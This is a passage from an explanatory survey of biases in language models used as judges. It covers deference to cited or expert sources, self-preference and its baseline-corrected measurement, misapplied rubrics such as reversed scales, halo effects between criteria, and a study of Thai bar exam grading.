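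*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) examines deference on questions with fixed answers, where it is clearly an error. It reports that models' deference in scientific, legal and medical tasks depended on which of four levels of expertise the endorser had. Steering the models away from this bias improved their performance, so they had been giving endorsements too much weight.

Models may also respond to the presence of a citation without assessing its quality. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on claims with and without citations. Both real and fabricated citations led the models to produce more false statements, while the prestige of the publication hardly mattered. The models weren't acting as judges, but a judge with the same habit would be using a rule that is too general, because it ignores what separates a strong source from a weak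 one.

Errors are harder to define for open-ended questions. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labelling an answer as an expert's shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18%, compared with 7% for labelling it as human-written. Experts may well write better answers on average, so some shift could be justified. But the judges' written reasons almost never mentioned such labels, unlike the CALM examples in which a judge openly praised citations. An evaluator who reads only those reasons could miss the effect.

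*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that participants rated arguments an average of 3.90 when they were labeled as human-written and 3.14 when they were labeled as AI-written. It concludes that source labels bias people more than they bias language models. Agreement with human raters is therefore a poor standard for deciding how much a judge should defer.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a model that stated opposing principles in different conversations, saying in one that an argument should be assessed on its merits whoever makes it, and in another that the source should be taken into account. The right principle depends on the task, so the evaluator has to tell the judge which one to apply. Someone grading student essays for reasoning would want the first, while someone screening medical advice they can't verify would want the second.

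A fair test of deference would vary whether the citation is real, whether the claim is true, and whether the judge can check the claim. Khurana and colleagues vary the first two. A judge that defers well should give weight to a real source when it can't check the claim, ignore the source when it can, and penalize a fabricated citation in both cases. Evaluators can reduce the need for deference by including the cited passage in the prompt, so the judge can check whether the source supports the answer.

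## Preferring the judge's own answers

Labels naming an answer's source can sway a judge, but judges may also favour their own answers when nothing in the prompt reveals who wrote them. Researchers call this self-preference, and it can distort results whenever a developer uses the same model to write and grade answers.

Self-preference is legitimate when the judge's own answer is better and harmful when it is worse. Suppose a judge and a rival model answer the same questions, and on 500 of them exactly one of the two is right: the judge on 400 and the rival on 100. When the judge then compares the answers, it picks its own on 380 of the 400 questions it got right and on 60 of the 100 it got wrong. Overall it picks itself 88% of the time, while a perfect judge would do so 80% of the time. The gap is only 8 points even though the judge preferred its own answer on 60% of the questions it got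 wrong.

### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tests whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compared summaries of news articles. When two models judge the same pair of summaries, one written by each, the probabilities they give their own summaries should add up to 1 if they agree about quality. The totals were above 1, so at least one model in each pair was favouring its own summaries.

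GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning (further training) on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognized their own more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition, though Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also swapped the source labels on the summaries. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary wrongly labelled as theirs. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset or to Llama 2.

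Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler cause, which is that judges favour familiar text and their own text is familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × sum of ln p_i ]

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th of n tokens. The perplexity is 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token had a probability of 0.1.

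They first compared eight judges with human voters on conversations from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This 52-point gap was the largest of the eight, and three weaker judges were slightly biased against their own answers.

Wataoka and colleagues then grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six open models they could test favored low-perplexity answers more than human voters did. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the judges treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same, which suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship. They couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, so they didn't test the explanation on it.

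Later work gives some support to familiarity as the cause. In the medical tests of *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. If self-recognition caused the bias, we would expect the names to strengthen it, unless the judges had already recognised their own answers. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own. Related models probably write alike, so familiarity explains this more easily than self-recognition does. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a similar finding that judges favour models that behave like them.

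But stated authorship can itself affect verdicts. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's biases verdicts in both directions.

Preferring familiar text resembles Reason's similarity matching, and the rule may have some merit. Garbled or confused writing is hard to predict, so a judge that penalises unpredictable text will often be right. The rule fails when a familiar answer is wrong or a better answer is unusual.

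### Questions with known answers

When a judge prefers its own answer on an open-ended task, researchers can't easily tell whether the judge is biased or its answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used tasks that a program can mark: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU), and Python exercises with test cases (MBPP+). Eleven open models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

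Much of the self-preference was legitimate. Models that did better on a task favoured their own answers more, but they also judged that task more accurately. On MATH500, when exactly one answer was right and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, that answer was the right one about 97% of the time.

To measure the harmful kind, Chen and colleagues used only questions that the judge got wrong and the rival got right:

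harmful self-preference propensity = (times the judge picks its own wrong answer) / (questions where its answer is wrong and the rival's is right)

They calculated this separately for each rival and averaged the seven results. In the example above, the propensity against the one rival is 60 / 100, or 60%. The measure tended to be higher for stronger models, reaching 86% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. That model picked its own wrong answer every time against five rivals, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. A weak rival is seldom right where a strong judge is wrong, so some of the 100% figures probably rest on very few questions, which makes the 86% average less reliable.

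They then tested whether writing out reasoning before the verdict, known as chain of thought, made a difference. Five judges gave verdicts first without reasoning, then after a standard chain of thought, which averaged about 100 to 240 tokens on MATH500. For long chains of thought, the researchers used related models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These models wrote about 800 to 1,500 tokens. The table shows the harmful propensity in each case.

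| Judge | MATH500: none | Standard | Long | MMLU: none | Standard | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% | 48.1% | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% | 73.4% | 68.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% | 63.6% | 40.4% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% | 68.4% | 63.3% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% | 76.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |

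The propensity fell at each step for every judge on both tasks, and it also fell at each step on the Python exercises. The step from no reasoning to standard reasoning is the cleaner comparison because the judge and its answers stay the same. The last step changes more than the amount of reasoning, because the long-reasoning models wrote their own answers and so got different questions wrong.

A judge doesn't count as preferring itself if it rates its own wrong answer and the rival's right answer as equally good, or if it picks a different answer after the order is swapped. Some of the fall in self-preference may therefore come from judges declaring more ties or becoming less consistent, rather than choosing the right answer more often.

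### Comparison with another model's wrong answers

The harmful propensity has a more basic limitation. A judge that couldn't answer a question may also struggle to grade other models' answers to it. It could pick its own wrong answer by guessing or because the mistake is tempting, and the measure would count this as self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a baseline to separate these cases. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and kept the rival's right answer. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference:

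excess = average of [ P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer) ]

On open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that a reference judge preferred the rival's answer.

In the earlier example, the judge picked its own wrong answer on 60 of 100 questions. Suppose it picks another model's wrong answer on 52 of the same 100. The excess is 60 − 52 = 8 points, and general difficulty with the questions accounts for 52 / 60, or 87%, of the original figure. Whether the excess is significant depends on the number of questions. If the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error over 100 questions is 0.4 / √100 = 0.04, and an excess of 0.08 is two standard errors above zero. With 25 questions, the same excess is one standard error above zero and could easily be chance.

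Roytburg et al. applied the baseline to four earlier experimental designs, including those from Chen et al., Panickssery et al., and *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of open-ended tasks. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported values were no longer statistically significant.

The average covers a wide range. The baseline accounted for 47% of the original figure for Qwen2.5-32B on AlpacaEval, and 167% for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, because the latter judge picked other models' wrong answers more often than its own. Since the average includes such cases, it doesn't mean that every judge loses nine-tenths of its bias. Some larger models kept a substantial excess, including Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU (23 points) and Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 (20 points).

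Small samples may also explain some of the lost significance. Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points on MATH500 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), but the test used only 29 questions.

Matching the answers in quality is harder without an answer key. The baseline requires both the judge's answer and its replacement to be worse than the rival's, but one of the two may still be much better than the other. On news summaries, GPT-4's corrected figures were about −18 and −23 points. The replacements came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, so GPT-4 may have preferred them because they were better than its own summaries.

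### Whether chain of thought reduces self-preference

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the comparison between judging with and without a standard chain of thought. The table gives the excess, in percentage points, for the same five judges.

| Judge | MATH500: no reasoning | With reasoning | MMLU: no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 | −12.2 |
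| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 | 18.9 | 10.3 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 10.3 |

They conclude that chain of thought helps in some cases but not consistently, and say that self-preference rose on MMLU. Their uncorrected MMLU figures did rise for four of the five judges, but the corrected figures in the table fell for all five. On MATH500, the corrected figures rose for three. The comparison is rough because the tests with reasoning covered many more questions. On MMLU, each judge had 58 to 145 questions without reasoning and 591 to 887 with it.

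The two papers are compatible on one point, because reasoning could make a judge better at spotting wrong answers in general without making it favour its own any less. Suppose the judge in the example writes out its reasoning and now picks its own wrong answer on 40 of the 100 questions and another model's on 33. The harmful propensity has fallen from 60% to 40%, as Chen and colleagues would expect, but the excess has only fallen from 8 points to 7, so the reasoning has barely reduced favouritism.

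The two papers differ on what the fall means. Chen and colleagues describe it as a reduction in self-preference bias, but their measure can't establish that without this kind of comparison. The uncorrected results also differ on MMLU, where standard reasoning lowered Chen and colleagues' measure for all five judges but raised Roytburg and colleagues' figure for four of them. The baseline can't explain that difference. It may arise because Chen and colleagues counted final verdicts, including ties, while Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probabilities behind the votes.

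A developer who only wants fewer wrong verdicts can use the harmful propensity, since a wrong endorsement does the same damage whatever its cause. The excess is more useful for deciding whether to switch judges. In the original example, an equally capable judge that didn't write the answers would still endorse about 52 of the 60 wrong ones.

### Open-ended answers and image captions

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference without an answer key. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 general requests on a ten-point scale. The researchers treated two answers as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then counted how often each model picked its own answer over an equal one, whichever answer came first. They subtracted how often the model picked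 a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, picking them in 74.1% of pairs compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, picking them in 19.3% of pairs compared with a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured those of other models, and three showed no clear bias.

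A score near zero doesn't always mean a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but it almost never picked the same answer in both orders, and it identified the better of two clearly unequal answers only 51% of the time. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking did about as badly on that check (55% and 51%), perhaps because the prompt asked for a single letter.

Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove all of a judge's general preferences for style and length, although Yang and colleagues say that it removes them. A judge that favors lists and also writes them will tend to pick its own answers. In the baseline pairs, the designated answer is no more likely than the other to contain a list, so the judge's preference for lists averages out there and isn't subtracted.

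To reduce the bias, the researchers had four judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three judges must have improved much less. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes raised the bias slightly, which adds to doubts about chain of thought as a remedy.

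*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) studied models that handle images as well as text. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images, then scored their own and one another's captions. To separate bias from quality, the researchers first adjusted for how generous each judge was and how widely its scores varied. They then measured how many standard deviations each judge's score for its own captions was above or below all the judges' scores for those captions.

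All twelve judges favoured their own answers. When they could see captions written by people, their self-preference scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, close to the maximum of about 3.2 that is possible with twelve judges. The scores measure how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many marks it adds to its own answers, so even a small difference gives a high score if the other eleven agree closely.

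Koyama and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which reuse parts of its training data or models. This again fits the familiarity explanation. Combining the scores of five judges reduced the bias. GPT-4o gave its own captions a standardised score of 1.08, while the combined judge gave them 0.23. The combined scores agreed with human ratings slightly more than GPT-4o's did on one benchmark and slightly less on another.

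Whether a judge favours its own answers or those of other models therefore depends on the models, the task and the measure. Every judge favoured its own answers in the caption study and the medical study, but nearly half of the judges in the study of general requests favoured other models' answers.

### A missing fact or a misapplied rule

A judge may endorse its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one. If it made an algebra mistake when solving a problem, it may repeat the mistake when checking the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned one image as showing beehives and a beekeeper, but the image showed wood and no beekeeper. As a judge, it gave this caption full marks, while most other judges scored it below their usual level. Gemini may have favoured its own caption, or it may have misread the image twice. Misreading it twice would be closer to what Reason calls a knowledge-based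 mistake.

In other cases, judging the answers takes little knowledge. Wataoka and colleagues describe a user who asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began its answer by explaining that a language model can't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4, as the judge, preferred its own answer. It seems to have treated its own stylistic habits as a rule for what a good answer looks like.

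The best evidence for separating the two comes from a further check by Roytburg and colleagues, in which the replacement had to give the same wrong final answer as the judge. If a judge picks its own answer only because it believes the conclusion, it should pick the replacement just as often. Eight of the eleven judges did so or favoured the replacement, so their errors look more like missing knowledge or guessing. The other three still favoured their own version, by 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. Since the final answers were the same, these three must have been responding to something else in the text, such as its wording or reasoning. That is closer to a rule-based mistake, although a judge could also hold a false belief about one of the steps.

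Another test is to supply the missing knowledge. The caption study did something similar by running every comparison with and without human captions. GPT-4o's self-preference was lower with them (0.55 against 1.08), as we would expect if it had been missing information, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's was higher (2.64 against 1.84). The human captions made Gemini's verdicts on its own captions differ more from the other judges' verdicts, so missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation for its bias.

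## Applying a rubric wrongly

A rubric is a set of written instructions about what a judge should consider, whereas position, length, citations and authorship can sway a judge without anyone asking it to consider them. Reason includes other people's instructions among the rules people can work from, so a judge can go wrong with a rubric in each of the three ways he described.

Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot that answers patients' questions. One criterion in the rubric is "advises the patient to see a doctor", which is sensible for a question about chest pain. A judge that deducts marks because an answer about visiting hours doesn't recommend a doctor has applied a sound criterion where it shouldn't. Another criterion is "mentions side effects". A judge that gives full marks to an answer listing the side effects of the wrong drug has faithfully applied a badly written criterion. A judge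 can also fail to apply a sound criterion, for example by noting that an answer about chest pain doesn't recommend a doctor and then giving it the top score anyway.

The hospital can fix the first problem by stating which questions the criterion covers, and the second by rewriting the criterion. Neither change would help with the last problem, because the criterion was already clear.

### Reversing the scale

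On most rating scales, a higher number means a better answer. A judge that has learned this will usually be right, so "higher is better" is a strong rule in Reason's sense. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested judges on rubrics that contradict this rule. They changed "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent", reversed the other levels to match, and left the criteria unchanged.

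To compare the two versions, they converted each reversed score s back to the normal scale, using 6 − s for a five-point scale and 11 − s for a ten-point scale. On a five-point scale, a judge that thinks a summary is one level below excellent should give it 4 on the normal scale and 2 on the reversed scale, which converts to 6 − 2 = 4. If the judge gives 4 on both scales, the reversed score converts to 2. A summary in the middle of the five-point scale should get 3 on both, so the test can't detect there whether the judge ignored the reversal.

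Kim and colleagues also ran the normal version a second time, as a repeat baseline, and calculated a deficit:

deficit = (agreement between two normal runs) − (agreement between a normal run and the converted reversed run)

Agreement here is the share of items that get exactly the same score. The researchers call the calculation "floor normalisation", and it works like the excess that Lukassen and colleagues calculated for other cues.

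On SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries, Google's Gemma-4-31B agreed with itself on 0.977 of scores when the scale stayed the same and 0.808 when it was reversed, a deficit of 0.169. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 had almost the same agreement after reversal, 0.819, but its agreement on the unchanged scale was lower, at 0.862, so its deficit was only 0.042 (calculated before rounding). The two judges would seem equally robust if compared only on agreement after reversal.

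The table gives the deficits for all seven judges. BiGGen-Bench has a separate rubric for each task, and RewardBench tests helpfulness and safety. MT-Bench used a ten-point scale, and the others used a five-point scale. Exact agreement is harder on a scale with more points, so deficits are comparable only within a column.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
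| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 settings, and in 30 it was above 0.02, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had a larger deficit than the 27-billion-parameter one on four of the five benchmarks. Some of the figures for OpenAI's commercial models are imprecise. For example, gpt-5-mini's deficit on BiGGen-Bench was 0.008, but its 95% interval extends to 0.100.

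On part of SummEval, gpt-4o-mini repeated 90.2% of its scores on the normal scale and 86.6% on the reversed scale, so the unfamiliar scale made it slightly less consistent. Only 65.0% of its scores agreed across the two scales, well below either baseline.

In Reason's terms, the prompt's "1 = Excellent" is a countersign, so a judge that ignores it doesn't lack information. But some of these errors may be closer to slips. A judge could correctly decide that a summary is excellent and then write 5 out of habit. Judges were prompted to give their reasoning before each score, so an evaluator could look for cases where the reasoning doesn't match the score.

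Ordinary choices about the rating scale and the prompt can also affect LLM judges' decisions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models and found that changing the rating scale alone could shift the measured bias in sentiment and toxicity ratings by up to 0.93 points. In a separate task, where judges marked answers as right or wrong, detailed prompts reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points. Accuracy rarely changed, so the stricter judges presumably rejected more correct answers as well as more incorrect ones.

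In their survey of research on rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that changing the judge doesn't help with biases caused by the structure of the prompt, such as the order of the criteria or the labels for the scores. The scale-reversal results don't fit that view well, because the deficit on SummEval ranged from 0.027 to 0.249 across judges given the same prompts and summaries.

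### Criteria that resist reversal, and the averaging remedy

The judges' deficits varied by criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, meaning whether the summary's claims match the source document, and their largest on coherence or relevance. On BiGGen-Bench, the least affected ability was grounding, which also involves checking an answer against supplied material, and one of the most affected was reasoning about other people's beliefs.

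Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check a criterion against a source. This would resemble how judges seem to default to position when neither answer is clearly better. There are exceptions to this pattern. The deficit for gpt-5.4 was largest on consistency (0.087), and safety was the second most affected ability on BiGGen-Bench even though its criteria were fairly explicit. A proper test would make the same criterion easier or harder to check while keeping the task the same.

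As a remedy, Kim and colleagues averaged the normal score with the converted reversed score. For example, a summary with a normal score of 4 and a converted score of 3 gets 3.5. Averaging raised agreement with human ratings over a single normal run in 13 of 14 settings. On benchmarks that compare pairs of answers, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 settings, and nine of these gains were statistically clear.

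However, averaging any two runs removes some noise. To check whether reversing the scale helped beyond that, the researchers compared the average of one normal and one reversed run with the averages of two normal runs and of two reversed runs, using four open models on five benchmarks. The mixed average did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 model-benchmark pairs. For Gemma on RewardBench, it beat two normal runs by 2.84 percentage points but two reversed runs by only 0.19, so most of the gain over normal runs came from using the reversed scale rather than from combining the two scales.

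Averaging also can't help if the judge never assessed the summaries. If a judge writes 4 for every summary on both scales, the 4 on the reversed scale converts to 2, and every summary averages (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. That average doesn't depend on the direction of the scale, but it contains no information about quality.

Reversing the scale usually affected rankings less than it affected individual scores. On SummEval, it lowered the correlation between system rankings by at most 0.085 more than a repeat run did. On BiGGen-Bench, the top system changed for two of the seven judges, but there were only four systems to rank. The bias therefore matters most to someone who uses individual scores, for example to reject answers below a cut-off.

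### Halo effects between criteria

People who rate several traits at once often let a general impression, or one striking quality, influence every score. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920. A teacher who likes a pupil's handwriting may also give the essay a higher mark for argument. A judge that does this applies evidence to the wrong score, because neat presentation is relevant to style but not to correctness.

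*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) looked for overlap between criteria in GPT-4o's judgments of answers to difficult user requests. GPT-4o scored the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The study then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores. A criterion's loading on a factor is, here, its correlation with that factor.

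Correctness, completeness and style all had loadings between 0.80 and 0.84 on the same factor. Multiplying the loadings of correctness and style on each of the three factors and adding the results gives the correlation that the analysis implies between them:

0.809 × 0.805 + 0.574 × 0.332 + 0.103 × (−0.327) ≈ 0.81

A high score for correctness therefore predicted a high score for style fairly well. Conciseness and safety were largely separate. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports even higher correlations between criteria on the same benchmark, above 0.93 for some judges.

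A high correlation between scores for different criteria doesn't prove a halo effect. Stronger models tend to write answers that are more correct, more complete and better presented, so an accurate judge would also give correlated scores. An evaluator could test for a halo effect by tidying an answer's layout without changing its facts, then checking whether the correctness score rises. The evaluator could also compare the correlations with those in human ratings, but human raters have halo effects too.

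In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe two further problems with listing criteria. The first is a criteria gap, where the judge ignores an important fault because no criterion mentions it. The second is entanglement, where the criteria interfere with one another. Chen and colleagues argue that every added criterion creates more opportunities for interference. Adding criteria to close a gap may therefore increase entanglement. They also report that rubrics improved accuracy on ordinary examples but reduced it on examples designed to mislead the judge. A criteria gap could explain the drop, since a misleading answer may satisfy every listed criterion and still be bad.

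### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt can limit halo effects. But the judge still sees the whole answer, so good presentation could influence its score even when the prompt asks only about correctness.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared giving LLM judges one criterion per request with giving them the whole rubric and asking for a separate verdict on each criterion. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each made 5,003 judgments on nine sets of human-labeled answers.

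This gave 27 comparisons of accuracy, one for each judge on each set. Accuracy was higher with the whole rubric in 13, lower in 11 and equal in three. Only two differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both were on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by people learning English, where reading the whole rubric raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. Without ELLIPSE, the overall differences were between −0.7 and +1.2 points.

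Individual verdicts still differed between the modes. Luna changed its verdict between the two modes on 24.3% of judgments, compared with 13.8% when identical whole-rubric requests were repeated on a sample. The other two judges also changed more verdicts between modes than on a rerun. The runs were eight days apart, so a model update could explain some of the changes. If the mode did cause them, it mostly replaced some errors with others.

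Rao and Callison-Burch didn't measure halo effects directly, but Luna's results on ELLIPSE are consistent with one. When Luna read the whole rubric, its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. We would expect this if reading the traits together pulled their scores towards a common level. In that case, the halo effect raised accuracy overall by making Luna less harsh on traits it had been scoring too low.

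Judging one criterion at a time took about five times as many requests and cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. These results don't justify spending more on it as a general way to improve accuracy. Separate prompts may still be worthwhile for evaluators who want to know which criterion an answer failed, provided they first check that the separate scores are more informative.

### Badly written criteria followed faithfully

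A criterion can also be wrong because its wording doesn't match what its author meant. In the same study, the judges often disagreed with human raters about top levels described in absolute terms, such as "Entirely accurate". On one set, Jev, a typed decision model, rarely chose the top level for factual accuracy, although people often did. But on another set, all the judges sometimes gave answers the top level for coherence when people had placed them one level lower.

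A trained essay rater may read "entirely accurate" as "no errors that matter". An LLM judge that hasn't been told about this convention may refuse the top level because of one trivial error. If so, it has applied the rubric's wording reasonably, and judging more carefully would not make it agree with the human rater.

The effect might be large for the learner essays, where people gave 36.3% of their scores at level 4 or 5, while Jev and the three language models each gave at most 4.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. For example, the criteria describe level 5 as native-like, and a rater used to learners' essays may apply that description more generously than a judge would.

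Their explanation is tentative because they developed it after seeing the errors, and there is evidence against it. Given the same criteria, Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, matched the human labels on 51.0% of the essay scores, almost the same as the 51.4% for individual human raters. So the wording can't have made accurate scoring impossible. Giving the judges an example essay for each level would show whether they lacked the convention.

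Agreement among judges doesn't reveal a badly written criterion, because judges that all read a phrase literally will reach the same verdict even when the person who wrote it would disagree. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the three language models' verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%.

Machine-written rubrics are another source of error. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, language models tend to write criteria about surface features such as format and length, and to leave out requirements such as whether a plan is feasible. A judge that follows such a rubric will favour long, well-formatted answers. In one experiment in the survey, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with automatically written ones. In another, replacing machine-written rubrics with human-written ones improved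 accuracy on 1,147 difficult pairs by an average of 27%.

Evaluators could avoid machine-written criteria by using one carefully written rubric for every task, but for any finite, fixed set of criteria, some definition of quality is provably uncorrelated with the rubric's scores. Suppose the only criteria are whether an answer gives an example and whether it cites a source. An evaluator collects eight answers, two for each combination of these features, and one answer in each pair is correct. Both answers in a pair get the same score, so the scores give no information about which is correct.

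The theorem shows that such a task exists, but an evaluator may never meet it. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that a fixed rubric becomes less likely to suit the tasks as they grow more varied, so evaluators should create criteria for each task. That is often practical only if a language model writes the criteria, which brings back the problem of poor machine-written rubrics. A reasonable compromise is to let a model draft the criteria and have people check them on a sample of answers, including some that look good but are wrong.

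### Sound criteria that don't affect the verdict

Many judging prompts ask for a score on each criterion and then an overall verdict, but the verdict may not follow from the scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* measures how well the criterion scores explain the overall verdicts, which it calls schematic adherence. If the verdict were always the average of the criterion scores, the scores would explain all of the variation in verdicts. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, they left more than 90% of it unexplained.

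Some of the unexplained variation may be noise, and some may come from the judge reasonably weighting the criteria differently from one question to the next. But when the variation is this large, an evaluator can't treat the criterion scores as an explanation of the verdict, because the judge may have scored accuracy correctly and then reached its verdict without using that score.

The evaluator can instead have a program calculate the total from the criterion scores. This ensures that every criterion counts, but it won't help much if a halo effect has already made the scores almost identical. A simple sum can also award undeserved marks, because some criteria matter only if others are met. Suppose a rubric offers 4 marks for code that works, 3 for clear comments and 3 for handling unusual inputs. Code that doesn't run could still score 3 out of 10 for its comments. The evaluator therefore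 has to decide which criteria are prerequisites and build that into the calculation.

### Three judges and a Thai bar exam

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows how differently judges can apply the same rubric. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 language models graded 15 essay answers, five for each of three questions. Every grader received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's essay.

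The regulation grades both whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is, so a correct answer alone isn't enough for a good mark. An essay with the correct answer scores 0 to 1 if its reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. An essay with a wrong answer but good reasoning scores 2 to 4.

Three essays on a question about company directors reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that decided the case. The regulation has no rule for grading this omission. The table gives the scores from the examiners and three of the models.

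| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5.4 Mini graded on the final answer alone. Its explanations repeatedly described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it still put the essays in the tier for correct answers with good reasoning. This is the clearest case of a judge failing to apply a sound criterion, because it had found the fault and the regulation required it to take reasoning into account. Its scores are close to those of examiners B and C, who considered the reasoning good, so an evaluator who compared only the scores would miss the error.

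GPT-5.4 Nano did the opposite on two of the three essays, placing them in the lowest tier for correct answers because of the missing citation.

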